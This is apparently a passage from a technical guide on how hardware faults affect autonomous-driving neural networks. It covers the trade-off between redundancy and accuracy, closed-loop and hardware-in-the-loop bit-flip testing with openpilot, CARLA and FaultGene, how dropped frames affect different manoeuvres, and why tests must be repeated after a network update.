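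### How much hardware errors matter

Hardware errors are arguably a minor risk, as the earlier comparison of redundancy with accuracy suggested. If a network misses a pedestrian in one frame in a million, or about every 28 hours, cutting its misses by 1% would prevent one every 2,800 hours. The accelerator from the earlier FIT calculation has an output-corrupting soft error only about every 71 million hours. The crash reports also point to missed obstacles, but they do not establish what caused the misses, and a silent hardware error would leave no trace for investigators.

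The hardware must still meet its failure-rate targets however many mistakes the network makes, and the unprotected accelerator exceeded its share of the allowance. Permanent faults also change the comparison between hardware errors and network mistakes. Suppose one car in 100,000 has a defective chip that corrupts one frame in 1,000. Averaged over the fleet, the resulting wrong outputs are about 100 times rarer than missed pedestrians. But the affected car produces 36 wrong outputs an hour, 1,000 times the rate at which its network misses pedestrians, and a software update may not fix the defect.

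The two arguments conflict only if a hardware check uses time that could have gone to a better network. Triplicating a few control programs takes 0.6 milliseconds and would hardly affect the network. A second copy of the network would take 40 milliseconds, which would probably be better used for a larger network. Checksums on every layer would take 6 milliseconds, and whether to use them depends on how much accuracy the network could gain from that time, which the engineer can measure.

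### Injecting faults while the car drives

Replaying recorded images shows whether an error changes the network's output, but not what the car would do next. In closed-loop testing, a simulator moves the car according to its commands and generates the next images from the new position. A brief steering error may then correct itself, or it may put the car where it can no longer avoid a collision. A useful test has four parts:

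1. Drive each scenario several times without faults or protection, to find the normal variation.
2. Turn on the protection without injecting faults, to count false alarms and the late commands that the checks cause.
3. Inject faults at different moments, with and without the protection.
4. Count collisions, lane departures and late commands as well as wrong outputs.

The choice of faults matters as much as the choice of scenes. Zhao and colleagues ran openpilot in CARLA and flipped two bits in its network's weights, an error that standard ECC can detect but not correct. Flipping random pairs of bits caused no collisions. The researchers then searched the 100 most influential weights for the bits that changed the planned path most. Flipping those bits at dangerous moments, such as when the car was close to the vehicle ahead, caused side collisions in 61% of runs and forward collisions in 24.5%.

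Random bit flips better indicate how often soft errors cause accidents, while flips chosen by a search show how bad the consequences can be. If the random test also had 400 runs, up to 0.75% of random flips could still cause a collision. A flipped weight stays wrong in every frame until the car reloads it, so the car should treat an uncorrectable ECC error as urgent.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces the simulated computer with the real one, so the test also covers delays and competition for the processor. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran CARLA on a workstation and the driving software on a Jetson Xavier or Orin computer. They flipped bits in the perception, planning and control programs. Errors in control did the most harm and errors in perception the least, as in Autoware. Perception in this system relies on cameras, so its robustness does not come only from comparison with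 lidar. They did not repeat the bit flips on their single-network system.

They also dropped camera frames, which shows what late results can do. The table gives the share of successful runs with the hand-written tests:

| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames dropped | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Tight curves | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
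| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

A protection method that makes 2% of frames late might look harmless in a test of steady driving but still cause one in eight overtaking manoeuvres to fail. The engineer should therefore set the limit on late frames according to the most demanding manoeuvre.

Closed-loop tests take a long time to prepare and run. FaultGene uses a language model to write them, which cuts preparation from an estimated 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault. The generated tests were slightly too mild in the hardest case, with 62.3% of overtaking runs successful at 10% dropped frames instead of 54.6%. Running the tests is still slow, since 1,000 runs of 12 minutes each take 200 hours, and even with no collisions they would only rule out collision rates above 0.3%. Closed-loop tests are therefore best for confirming a few final designs, after quicker injection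 tests on the network alone have narrowed down the candidates.

### Measuring again after an update

A new version of the network can invalidate both the layer ranking and the timing measurements. Zhao and colleagues moved to a later version of openpilot with a redesigned network and 16-bit weights instead of 32-bit ones. Their old list of critical bits no longer applied, so they had to repeat the search. Bit flips chosen to cause unwanted acceleration led to forward collisions in 43.75% of runs with the old version and 27.5% with the new one. The new network is not necessarily safer, because the test of the new version covered only two of the four scenarios.

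Outdated measurements are hard to spot because the car may drive normally until a fault occurs:

| Failure | Symptom | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Checks take too long on slow frames | Late commands in heavy traffic, although the average time looks fine | Timing of the whole system under load |
| An outlier check rejects a genuine change | Weak or late braking in an emergency | Emergency scenes without faults |
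| Identical copies share a mistake | The copies agree but an obstacle is missing | Comparison with the lidar check |
| A permanent fault affects both copies | The copies agree, but one car keeps giving answers that other cars do not | A stored image with a known answer |
| An update makes the layer ranking obsolete | No symptom in normal driving; more harmful errors escape when faults occur | New fault injection on the updated network |
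| An update makes the timing profile obsolete | Missed deadlines begin after the update, without any faults | New worst-case measurements on the car's computer |

After each update, the engineer should measure the timing first, since a missed deadline can cause harm even without a hardware fault. The stored checksums of the weights need recalculating, because the old ones would trigger an alarm on every frame. Range limits and checksum thresholds may also need new values. Repeating the 1.9 million injections from the earlier 50-layer example would take about 21 hours at 40 milliseconds per run, which is manageable for each release. The lidar check's detection limits can stay the same because they depend on the sensor and road geometry, not the network's weights.
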